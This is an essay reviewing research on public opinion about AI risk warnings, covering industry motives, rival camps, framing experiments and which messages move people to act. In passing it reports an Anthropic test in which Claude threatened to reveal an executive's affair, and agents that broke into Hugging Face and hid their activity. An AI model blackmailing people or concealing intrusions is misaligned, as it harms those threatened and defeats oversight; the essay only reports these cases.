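
A 2023 editorial in Nature argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop one, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It said the image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, said that industry leaders' letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Her complaint holds even if the executives are sincere, because their control of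 the agenda still leaves less room for other people.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) adds that talk of extinction helps companies recruit staff and news outlets attract readers. Academics with no ties to industry can therefore promote its interests without meaning to. This also makes the argument that AI risk is an industry cause hard to refute, because on this account almost anyone who mentions the risk is helping the companies.

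Some people who want faster AI development also distrust these warnings, because they think the warnings lead to too much regulation. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* that frightening rhetoric pushes politicians towards rules that would block useful inventions. Critics such as Kayser-Bril, by contrast, think the warnings save companies from regulation. The warnings might have both effects to some degree, but only one can be the main effect.

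### People with nothing to sell, and companies that fight rules

Many people who warn about AI have no product to promote. Bengio (2024), a Turing Award winner, discusses extinction alongside present human rights problems and the concentration of economic and political power, topics that would be unlikely to help promote AI companies. He argues that people who disagree about the odds can still agree that extinction deserves special attention, if only to make sure its probability is tiny. Warnings about AI also predate the companies' products. In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who now wants to stop AI development, published a plan for designing a benevolent AI.

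Their independence is not complete, though, and a sceptic can fairly ask who funds their warnings even when they own no shares in AI companies. Justen recounts that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, their first major investor, in 2010. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $530 million on reducing the risks of advanced AI. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and reportedly moved a stake now worth over $500 million into a separate nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic the same year. Justen discloses that his own employer receives money from the foundation.

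*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those in industry agreed most, on average, that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a five-point scale, agreement averaged 3.57 among industry respondents, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. The industry group had fewer than 20 people, so its gap with academics could easily be chance, and only about a tenth of those invited replied. Engineers also don't write their companies' public statements. The result still fits poorly with the view that the whole industry uses warnings as a sales pitch, since people in the industry should then express the most alarm, at least in public.

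AI's backers have also fought regulation. In 2025 Sacks and his allies tried to penalise states that regulated AI, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also notes new political funds meant to elect opponents of AI regulation. This behaviour counts against the theory of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted burdensome rules to keep out its rivals would not fight them. It is consistent with Kayser-Bril's argument, under which companies would warn about the distant future while resisting rules that apply now.

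Support for binding rules that would soon burden a company is a better test of its sincerity. The White House accord fails this test because it is voluntary. Amodei's call for mandatory oversight comes closer to passing, but Sacks dismissed it as regulatory capture. People who are suspicious of a company can therefore find a bad motive whether it opposes rules or asks for them.

### Four camps and their labels

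Listeners also judge a speaker by the group they seem to belong to. Justen calls these groups "tribes", because their members share assumptions, events, funders and ways of gaining status. Four of them matter most for the argument about warnings:

| Camp | What its members fear most | How they see extinction warnings | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | Present harms such as bias, surveillance and exploited workers | Speculation that helps companies | Accountability for systems already in use |
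| AI safety | Loss of control and, increasingly, job loss and concentrated power | A serious account of what could happen | Research on control, oversight and, for some, a halt |
| Accelerationists | Delay, and "safety" as a cover for government or corporate power | A doomsday fantasy | As little regulation as possible |
| Populist critics | Corporate elites gaining power at everyone else's expense | An admission that the builders are gambling with other people's lives | Protection for jobs and children, and a say over data centres |

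The ethics camp grew out of research in the mid-2010s on bias in tools such as facial recognition. The safety camp began in online forums of the 1990s, whose members at first wanted to build superhuman AI as fast as possible. Accelerationism appeared on Twitter in late 2022, and although fewer people now use the name, the "Tech Right" around President Trump took up its ideas. The populists are a looser alliance. In an interview with Qureshi in June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun described them as labour unions, social conservatives, environmentalists and defenders of states' rights, who have little in common except distrust of the companies.

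Sun said that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. It suggests a pessimist who would have blocked the Industrial Revolution and kept everyone on the farm. Listeners use the label to judge which side someone is on before they hear the argument, which makes the view harder to hold. Sun thinks it steers impressionable young researchers away from safety work, and she called it an "extremely effective insult" in Washington. Technical safety research has suffered less, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. Her evidence comes from interviews and conversations, many of them off the record, so the size of the effect is unknown.

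Politer labels can also mark people as members of a group. Bristow and colleagues observe that calling bias a "near-term" issue implies that the people working on it are short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters those who apply it to themselves. Using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the people it affects.

Suspicion also affects what the public gets to read. When Sun writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether the claim is just marketing. She checks with people in companies, universities, both political parties and independent research, and treats their agreement as a sign that a risk is probably not hype. This is sound because people with different motives are unlikely to invent the same danger.

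### What divides ethics from safety

The ethics camp's main complaint is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of human extinction from AI draws attention away from harms AI does now. Its proponents argue that attention, talent and money are limited, that extinction talk takes a share that would otherwise go to present harms, and that the people who lose out are mostly those AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the result as "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative threat.

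The argument depends mostly on its second part, which could be wrong even if the other two are right. A frightening story about the future may bring new people and money to AI policy as a whole, in which case work on present harms loses nothing. Researchers have begun to test this in experiments. Safety advocates also reply that if AI might escape control, working only on present harms is like rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. That reply depends on how likely an escape is, which Bristow and colleagues identify as one of the root disagreements. Most of the safety camp thinks developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while the ethics camp considers the chance negligible for the foreseeable future.

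The camps also differ in values, and these differences would remain even if the two sides were civil to each other. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, which makes extinction overwhelmingly important. Ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off.

Much of the remaining difference between ethics and safety researchers is style and background. Ethics researchers draw on social science and critical theory, and safety researchers on control problems and technical guarantees, so each group finds the other's work vague or naive. They often study similar things under different names. Ethics researchers ask for transparency and safety researchers ask for interpretability, but both want to know why a model gave a particular answer. Both groups also think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility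 seriously, and they support many of the same policies.

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation using 6,442 papers on ethics or safety from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified each paper by its vocabulary and each author by their papers, then looked at who wrote with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83 percent of collaborations were within one camp. Links between the camps also seemed to depend on very few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the camps.

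These numbers probably exaggerate the divide. When two people write a safety paper together, it counts toward the safety label for both, so co-authors look alike partly because they share papers. The 58 percent figure is also less striking given that it was still 53 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. And just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both camps. The two fields do mostly work apart, but many researchers do some work in both.

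### Does distrust weaken support for limits?

The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. It found that 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. The remaining quarter took neither side.

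Trippenbach and colleagues, who report the survey, think this distrust is part of a wider grievance. Men and better-off people were more optimistic about AI, and other research shows that wealthier people trust institutions more. They suggest that people who are well served by the system may see AI as part of it, while others may see AI as another change that happens to them without their consent. The explanation is plausible, but it combines findings from separate surveys. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023), which reports an older survey of 3,524 American adults, found that "techno-skepticism" was an important influence on attitudes to AI. Its measure of techno-skepticism combines cynicism about developers' intentions with discomfort about new technology, so it can't show how much the cynicism matters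 by itself.

In a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans by Bullock and colleagues, people who trusted AI companies less tended to see more danger in AI. The correlation between trust in the companies and perceived risk was −0.39. If distrust led people to dismiss the danger, the correlation would be positive. With trust in government and in AI itself held constant, people one standard deviation below average in trust of the companies scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in support for slowing AI down and 0.11 higher in support for bans.

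Distrust of government, unlike distrust of companies, went with less support for limits on AI, by 0.23 for slowing AI and 0.20 for bans per standard deviation. People who distrust companies also tend to distrust governments (a correlation of 0.50). For someone one standard deviation below average in trust of both, the two associations nearly cancel out, at +0.04 for slowing AI and −0.09 for bans. This matters for the grievance theory because anger at elites in general may not go with support for limits, even though anger at companies alone does.

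When Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to their model, the link between distrust of companies and support for a slowdown halved, and the link between distrust and support for bans disappeared. Distrust may therefore raise support for these policies largely by making AI seem more dangerous. But people who fear AI may instead come to distrust whoever builds it. The measure of trust also included a question about whether AI's creators can control it, which is close to asking about risk.

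*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Distrust may still increase support by raising perceived risk, which did predict support. The model controlled for perceived risk, so it would hide an effect of that kind. Support was also measured only by whether respondents agreed that AI "requires regulation", a statement that many technology executives would accept. When respondents chose between specific proposals, putting safety ahead of innovation affected their choices about four times as much as having governments rather than firms in charge.

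Neither study supports the idea that distrust of the industry makes people oppose limits. A survey for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 moratorium letter, had similar results. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that one in five Americans trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, yet nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The quarter of respondents who knew most about what AI can already do were somewhat more likely to trust nobody (26 percent) and more likely to want strong regulation.

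Distrust has more influence on whom people want in charge. Respondents preferred international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to technology companies when asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Only those who knew least about AI put the companies first. In the focus groups, conservatives who disliked bureaucracy accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or governments to enforce them badly. Both groups would least trust an agreement that leaves companies to check themselves.

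## How frames change concern about loss of control

People's reaction to a warning about AI depends partly on who gives it and partly on which aspect of AI it emphasizes. Experiments since 2020 suggest that framing has an effect, but usually a small one. The size matters because if a change of emphasis could make people much more or less afraid of losing control, polls would mostly reflect what respondents had last heard, and whoever chose the emphasis would have great influence over the demand for joint limits.

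### How a frame changes a judgement

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman explain framing by the considerations people draw on when they form an opinion. A consideration has to be available, which means that the person already knows and understands it. Someone who has never heard that an AI agent might copy itself to another computer can't worry about it. The consideration also has to come to mind at the right moment, and a frame helps by mentioning it. Finally, the person has to find it relevant and give it some weight against everything else they believe. A simple formula describes the result:

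attitude = (weight₁ × value₁) + (weight₂ × value₂) + ...

Each value is how good or bad the person thinks one aspect of AI is, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a voter rates AI's medical uses at +3, its effect on jobs at −1 and the danger of losing control at −4. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, her overall attitude is +0.4, or mildly favourable. A news report about runaway agents might change the weights to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 without changing her ratings. Her overall attitude would then fall to −1.3.

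The formula also suggests that a frame will fail when it repeats a consideration people already weigh heavily, or when it raises one they dismiss. Someone who thinks runaway AI is a fantasy will give it no weight however often it comes up. Frames should matter most when a subject is new and people have few settled views about it.

Ordinary polls can't isolate the effect of a frame, because people choose what they read. Someone who finishes an article about runaway AI was probably worried before opening it. Survey experiments avoid this by assigning texts at random, but the size of the effect still depends on which groups are compared. Groups that read opposite messages usually differ more than a group that reads one message and a group that reads nothing. A long article may also teach readers something new, in which case the experiment measures the effect of information as well as emphasis.

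### Working out the size of an effect

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested two frames that often appear in science news. In March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, the researchers gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. Some participants then read a "social progress" sentence, which said that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which said that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither. Everyone then answered questions about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers averaged the answers into a support score from 0 to 4.

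Support averaged 2.59 after the progress sentence and 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence. To judge whether a gap of 0.18 points is large, we need to know how much people differ anyway. Researchers therefore divide the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread, which was about 0.92 here:

standardised effect = (2.59 − 2.41) / 0.92 ≈ 0.20

Bingaman and colleagues report a slightly lower effect size, 0.17. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. With an effect of 0.17, if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about progress would be the more favourable about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the sentences had no effect.

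Neither sentence significantly changed scores from the 2.50 among people who read no frame. People who read both sentences scored 2.55, which was not significantly different from the score of either group that read only one. Of the experiments on AI frames described here, only this one gave the same people opposing messages, as a political debate would.

Some participants also saw pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, friendly robots, or the murderous film AIs Skynet and Ultron. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they seemed to strengthen the effect of a sentence that matched them. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the voice assistants with the progress sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains with the Pandora's box sentence. That gap probably exaggerates the effect, because it compares the two extremes among sixteen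 groups of about 120 people each. With so many small groups, chance alone would typically separate the highest and lowest by about 0.3 points.

Full articles have more influence than single sentences. Another American experiment, conducted in May 2024 with 3,165 respondents, used mock news articles of about 400 words. One described AI's benefits for health care, jobs, public safety and education, and the other its risks in the same areas. On a seven-point scale, people who read the risk article rated AI's future effects 0.80 points lower than people who had read only a definition. The benefit article raised the rating by 0.40 points.

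The articles changed people's opinions about policy less than their beliefs. The risk article raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points, about a quarter of its effect on their beliefs, and the benefit article did not reduce it. Many respondents may already have rated regulation as very important, which would have left little room for an increase. The risk article also covered several dangers, mostly everyday ones such as surveillance and medical errors, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a warning about losing control.

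### Do extinction headlines crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis in three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

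Participants in three of the four groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI's threats to humanity's existence, another about the harms AI does now, and the third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in tone or political slant.

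Across the three studies, participants rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. These are the effects of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines:

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
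|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
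| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would probably have fallen below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

The headlines made existential risk seem more plausible. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1, which is common on five-point scales, the effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a little larger than the effect of Bingaman's sentences.

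If these headlines distracted people from immediate risks, concern about those risks would fall. Six of the seven effects are positive, though only one of those is statistically significant. The exception is in Study 2, where ratings of how significant immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points. That result only just missed statistical significance, and it is the best evidence for distraction in the three studies. But more people answered the same question in Study 3, and their ratings did not fall. Judging by its p-value, the margin of error in Study 3 runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not a large one.

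The results suggest that people can become more worried about one danger without worrying less about another. Participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading about existential threats.

Respondents rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, even though human extinction would be far worse than biased software. Some may not have been thinking of extinction when they answered.

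Ratings can't test every version of the distraction hypothesis, because a participant can give every danger a high score, while a minister with time for one bill or a foundation with money for one grant has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, similarly accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether extinction talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Kayser-Bril's argument is about the European Commission, an institution that also has to choose between priorities, so these experiments don't refute it.

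In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate about current and apocalyptic risks shouldn't be "either-or". That is reasonable advice for deciding what to tell the public, but a legislature with limited time may still have to choose between the two.

### Fear, hope and the choice of remedy

A frame that makes people more worried may not make them favour a particular policy. For her master's dissertation at Oxford, which she summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, Johanna compared fearful and hopeful articles in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. A control group read no article. The other three groups each read an article saying that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising work to reduce them,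 and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

The fear article raised perceived existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among readers of the fear article, 9 percent called the risk extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which may have limited its effect.

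All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. If each group had about 300 people, the experiment would often have missed a gap smaller than about 0.23 standard deviations. Hope may therefore win modestly more support for regulation than fear does, or the two may be equally effective.

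Johanna attributes the hope article's possible advantage to its making regulation seem more likely to work. Readers who expected regulation to be effective supported it more, as did those who found their article credible. Fear was also associated with more support, so the hope article's higher score did not come simply from replacing fear with hope. However, Johanna randomly assigned the articles but not the belief that regulation works, so it is uncertain whether that belief increased support or support increased the belief. People who already favour regulation may be more willing to say it will succeed.

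For a six-month pause on some AI development, however, the fear article increased support most, and people who felt hopeful after reading were less supportive. This matters for collective governance because a pause is a limit that countries adopt together, while a country can set up a regulator by itself. Campaigners who make their message more hopeful to win support for a regulator could lose support for a pause.

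This is only one dissertation, though, and Johanna warns that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each emotional tone, so something other than tone might explain the differences.

Readers of the fear and hope articles were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or talk about AI risk. But these were only intentions, and Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages have not led to sustained public mobilisation.

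Stories about individual people can also raise concern. In Tabi Ward's honours project, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk such as facial recognition bias, deepfakes or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, while the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Both raised concern, but the version with a victim raised it more, apparently because readers found it more vivid.

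This is difficult to apply to loss of control, because an event that might affect billions of people in the future has no victim to interview. However, the project's most compelling story was also the only one set in the future. It was about someone harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent, so an invented victim can evidently be vivid enough.

A commenter on the post objected that concern is a good measure of success only if people also come to understand something true. A vivid story could easily raise concern about an unlikely danger, and none of these experiments tested whether participants' fears became more accurate.

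### Experiments on loss of control itself

Describing AI as though it had thoughts and intentions can also make loss of control easier to imagine. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes what readers believe. Their experiment ran from January to May 2026 and included direct questions about losing control.

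The participants were Americans with no background in computer science. They read seven or eight pages of articles, either about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or about recommendation systems like those used by Netflix and Amazon. For each technology, one version described it in human terms and the other avoided doing so. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

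A fifth group read warnings about catastrophic AI risks, including an account of an Anthropic simulation in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, 815 participants remained, 97 of them in the fifth group.

Human-like language had little or no effect on fear of losing control when the researchers combined the results for the two technologies. For language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive. The combined result counts against the idea that describing AI as an agent is enough to make people afraid of it, at least after one reading.

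The warnings made participants more negative about AI's effect on society, which was measured with the same question before and after reading. Their effect on fear of losing control is harder to judge because Hou and colleagues asked different questions the second time. They first asked whether people might rely too heavily on AI for important decisions, and later whether people might become unable to turn advanced systems off. The later questions described more extreme events, and average agreement fell in every group, including the one that had just read the warnings. The researchers also found that the warnings reduced confidence in safety testing, but those questions changed too, so the wording may partly explain that result.

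Comparing the groups avoids this problem, since all of them answered the same questions. On the five-point scale, agreement fell by 0.14 points among people who read the warnings, about 0.35 among those who read about language models and about 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. The warnings therefore seem to have left people more worried than the other articles did. But the gap between the warnings group and the language-model group is only about 0.2 points, which could be chance, and the paper's main analysis did not test it.

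The gap between readers of the two kinds of neutral article was larger, at almost 0.4 points. One of the later questions was whether AI might act in ways that nobody fully understands. Readers of the language-model articles had just seen that claim, so some may have been repeating it. Even so, the kind of AI people had in mind seems to have mattered more than whether the text used human-like verbs.

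FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide published in March, advises advocates to make AI sound less like an agent. FrameWorks, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate social issues, found that Americans tend to see technology as a helpful tool and blame its harms on "bad actors". This makes them underestimate the need to regulate companies. They also tend to think AI works by itself, which makes it harder for them to notice the people who build and use it.

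The guide recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. It advises advocates to explain that people choose the data, design the system and interpret the results. It also advises them to say that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" society's biases, connect those biases to the power of large companies, and give real examples. In one example, police forces use old arrest records to decide where to patrol, which can send even more officers to Black neighbourhoods that the police already patrol too heavily. The guide also recommends appealing to justice as a shared value.

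Three surveys support some of this advice. Their 7,867 participants read either a short message or nothing. Explaining human involvement in AI reduced the belief that AI doesn't need people by about 4 to 6 percent. The "echo" metaphor increased understanding that biased generative AI can cause harm by about 2 percent when it referred to bias alone, and by 6.5 percent when it also mentioned powerful interests. According to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, the surveys ended in March 2023, only four months after ChatGPT's release. The surveys also included policy questions, but the published results supporting the recommendations all concern beliefs.

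The guide's claim about fear of an AI takeover rests mainly on focus groups and interviews. Some participants who had said that AI might one day take over seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious. FrameWorks regards this as correcting a misconception, but AI's lack of consciousness is no reason to worry less about a takeover, because whether people can stop an AI system depends on what it can do and what it has access to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity, which doesn't require consciousness.

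FrameWorks wants to make fears about humanity's survival less prominent so that people can concentrate on what they can control. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that advocates don't need to do this to make people care about present harms.

### How long framing effects last

A frame can influence an election or a treaty only if its effect lasts much longer than most of these experiments did. Some evidence on how long effects last comes from experiments in which chatbots tried to change people's political views. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and about a third in the United States. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author of the studies, said that effects lasting even a month are comparatively rare in social science.

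If the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines faded at the same rate, about a tenth of a standard deviation would be left after a month. The remaining effect may be even smaller, because a headline, unlike a chatbot, can't answer objections.

Repeated exposure might make up for this fading. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied repetition in everyday use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups. In the first, a chatbot covertly argued against the participant's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The third used only an ordinary chatbot.

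Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate AI's power to persuade voters, because people in ordinary life don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument.

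Experiments on frames may exaggerate their effects for the same reason, since the researchers make sure that participants see the message. The mock-news study excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. Most voters come across AI risk in passing, in the headline of an article they may not open or a remark in a speech about something else. If these brief encounters work like the chatbot's covert arguments, even months of them may do little to change how worried people are about losing control of AI.

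The comparison is imperfect because the covert chatbot argued against opinions people already held, while many voters may not yet have a firm view on losing control of AI. Some of the news in 2026 was also far more prominent than a chatbot's passing remark. A major incident can dominate the headlines for days, and people discuss it openly with friends and colleagues. Such attention may be more like the open conversation, but Velez and colleagues did not test this.

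## Which warnings move people from worry to action

A frightening message has little political effect if the people it frightens still care more about other issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues.

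In the same poll, 25 percent of voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2 percent both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. That is about 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction (2 out of 27). Among everyone else, between 5 and 6 percent ranked AI highly (4 out of 73). Rounding makes both figures rough, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made little difference to how high a voter ranked it.

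Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's political polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Polls gave little warning of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans in 2022, and opinion collapsed only after the Supreme Court overturned the ruling.

There are other possible reasons why people who call extinction likely don't vote on the issue. Voters who expect it in fifty years may want help with the rent first, and those who think nobody can stop it have no reason to choose a candidate based on it. Some may have called extinction likely without much thought, since their answer had no consequences for them. A more vivid warning might move voters who think the danger is distant, but fatalists need to hear about a remedy that could work.

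AI ranked low outside the United States too. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of five countries considered it a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. By contrast, *UK Compass*, which draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, reports that strong views on AI increasingly shape how people vote. But one survey can't show that an influence is growing, and a person can want stricter rules on AI and still vote based on other issues.

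### A contest between 18 messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The warnings covered six themes, with three on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

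When people rate messages one at a time, they often give nearly all of them high marks. The researchers avoided this with best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and participants picked the most and least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions and so saw 60 messages, counting repeats. Each of the 18 messages therefore appeared about 3.3 times per person, and each theme appeared 10 times.

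The simplest way to score a message is to compare how often people pick it as best and as worst:

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown

Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times would score about +0.14. Scores can range from −1, for a message picked as worst every time it appeared, to +1, for one always picked as best.

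Messages about jobs had the highest average score, those about children also scored well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children were the most consistent, all scoring about the same.

This ranking can't show that warnings about extinction have no effect. Each question produces one best and one worst message, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores add up to zero. One theme must come last even if all six would move people to act. Suppose the jobs messages would persuade 20 people in 100 to sign a petition and the extinction messages would persuade 15. Jobs would come first and extinction might well come last, but the order could be the same if the figures were 2 and 0. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that read no message and a count of what people in each group then did.

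The result also depends on a few individual messages. One message about mental health, in which an AI therapist made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme. The other two averaged about zero. A single clumsy message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way, although the theme did poorly in most parts of the sample. Extinction came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract implies that it came last everywhere.

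Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for extinction's low score. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes dramatic, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers acknowledge having no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI. Nuclear war is a difficult case for their explanation, because a 1983 television film about it, "The Day After", did influence public opinion. They reply that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If that is right, extinction may be a poor theme for warnings only until people have seen AI cause something comparable.

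The high score for jobs also warrants caution, because people in focus groups cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

### What people did when they could sign something

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the majorities who tell pollsters they are concerned and the few who campaign. The lab planned to have people read about different harms, including job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk, and then to test whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign group. The plan allowed for eight versions of the experiment in each of two countries.

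The preregistered British trial, from March 2026, randomly assigned 3,467 adults, about 430 to each version if the researchers kept to the planned eight. On their index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the most mobilising harm. If so, extinction was about a seventh as mobilising as environmental harm. But a campaigner still couldn't use the index to work out how many extra people a warning about extinction would bring to a meeting.

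Extinction was a weak theme in both the British and American studies, but jobs came first in the American test and well behind environmental harm in the British one. One reason is that the American test had no messages about the environment, so that theme could not have come first. British and American workers may also see unemployment differently, and the American result may reflect what people find compelling more than what they would act on.

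By the end of the British trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a far lower rate in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In late 2024, participants could choose among three petitions, which called for promoting AI and automation, protecting workers from them, or both. Nearly 43 percent said they intended to sign, but only about 3 percent of all participants did.

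Participants in that study had to follow a link to Change.org after finishing the survey, and many probably didn't bother. The petitions were also about the economy, at a time when few people had used an AI agent. So we can't use the two studies to estimate what share of the public would sign a petition about losing control of AI, but they do show that stated intentions may be a poor guide to what people do.

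Battiston and colleagues also had some participants read a statement by a fictional politician. A pessimistic statement, in which the politician predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. But overall, the political statements made people less willing to sign a petition. Those who read an optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing than people who read nothing. The researchers think this helps explain why politicians have been slow to campaign on AI. Raising the subject may change some people's views without gaining a politician any active supporters.

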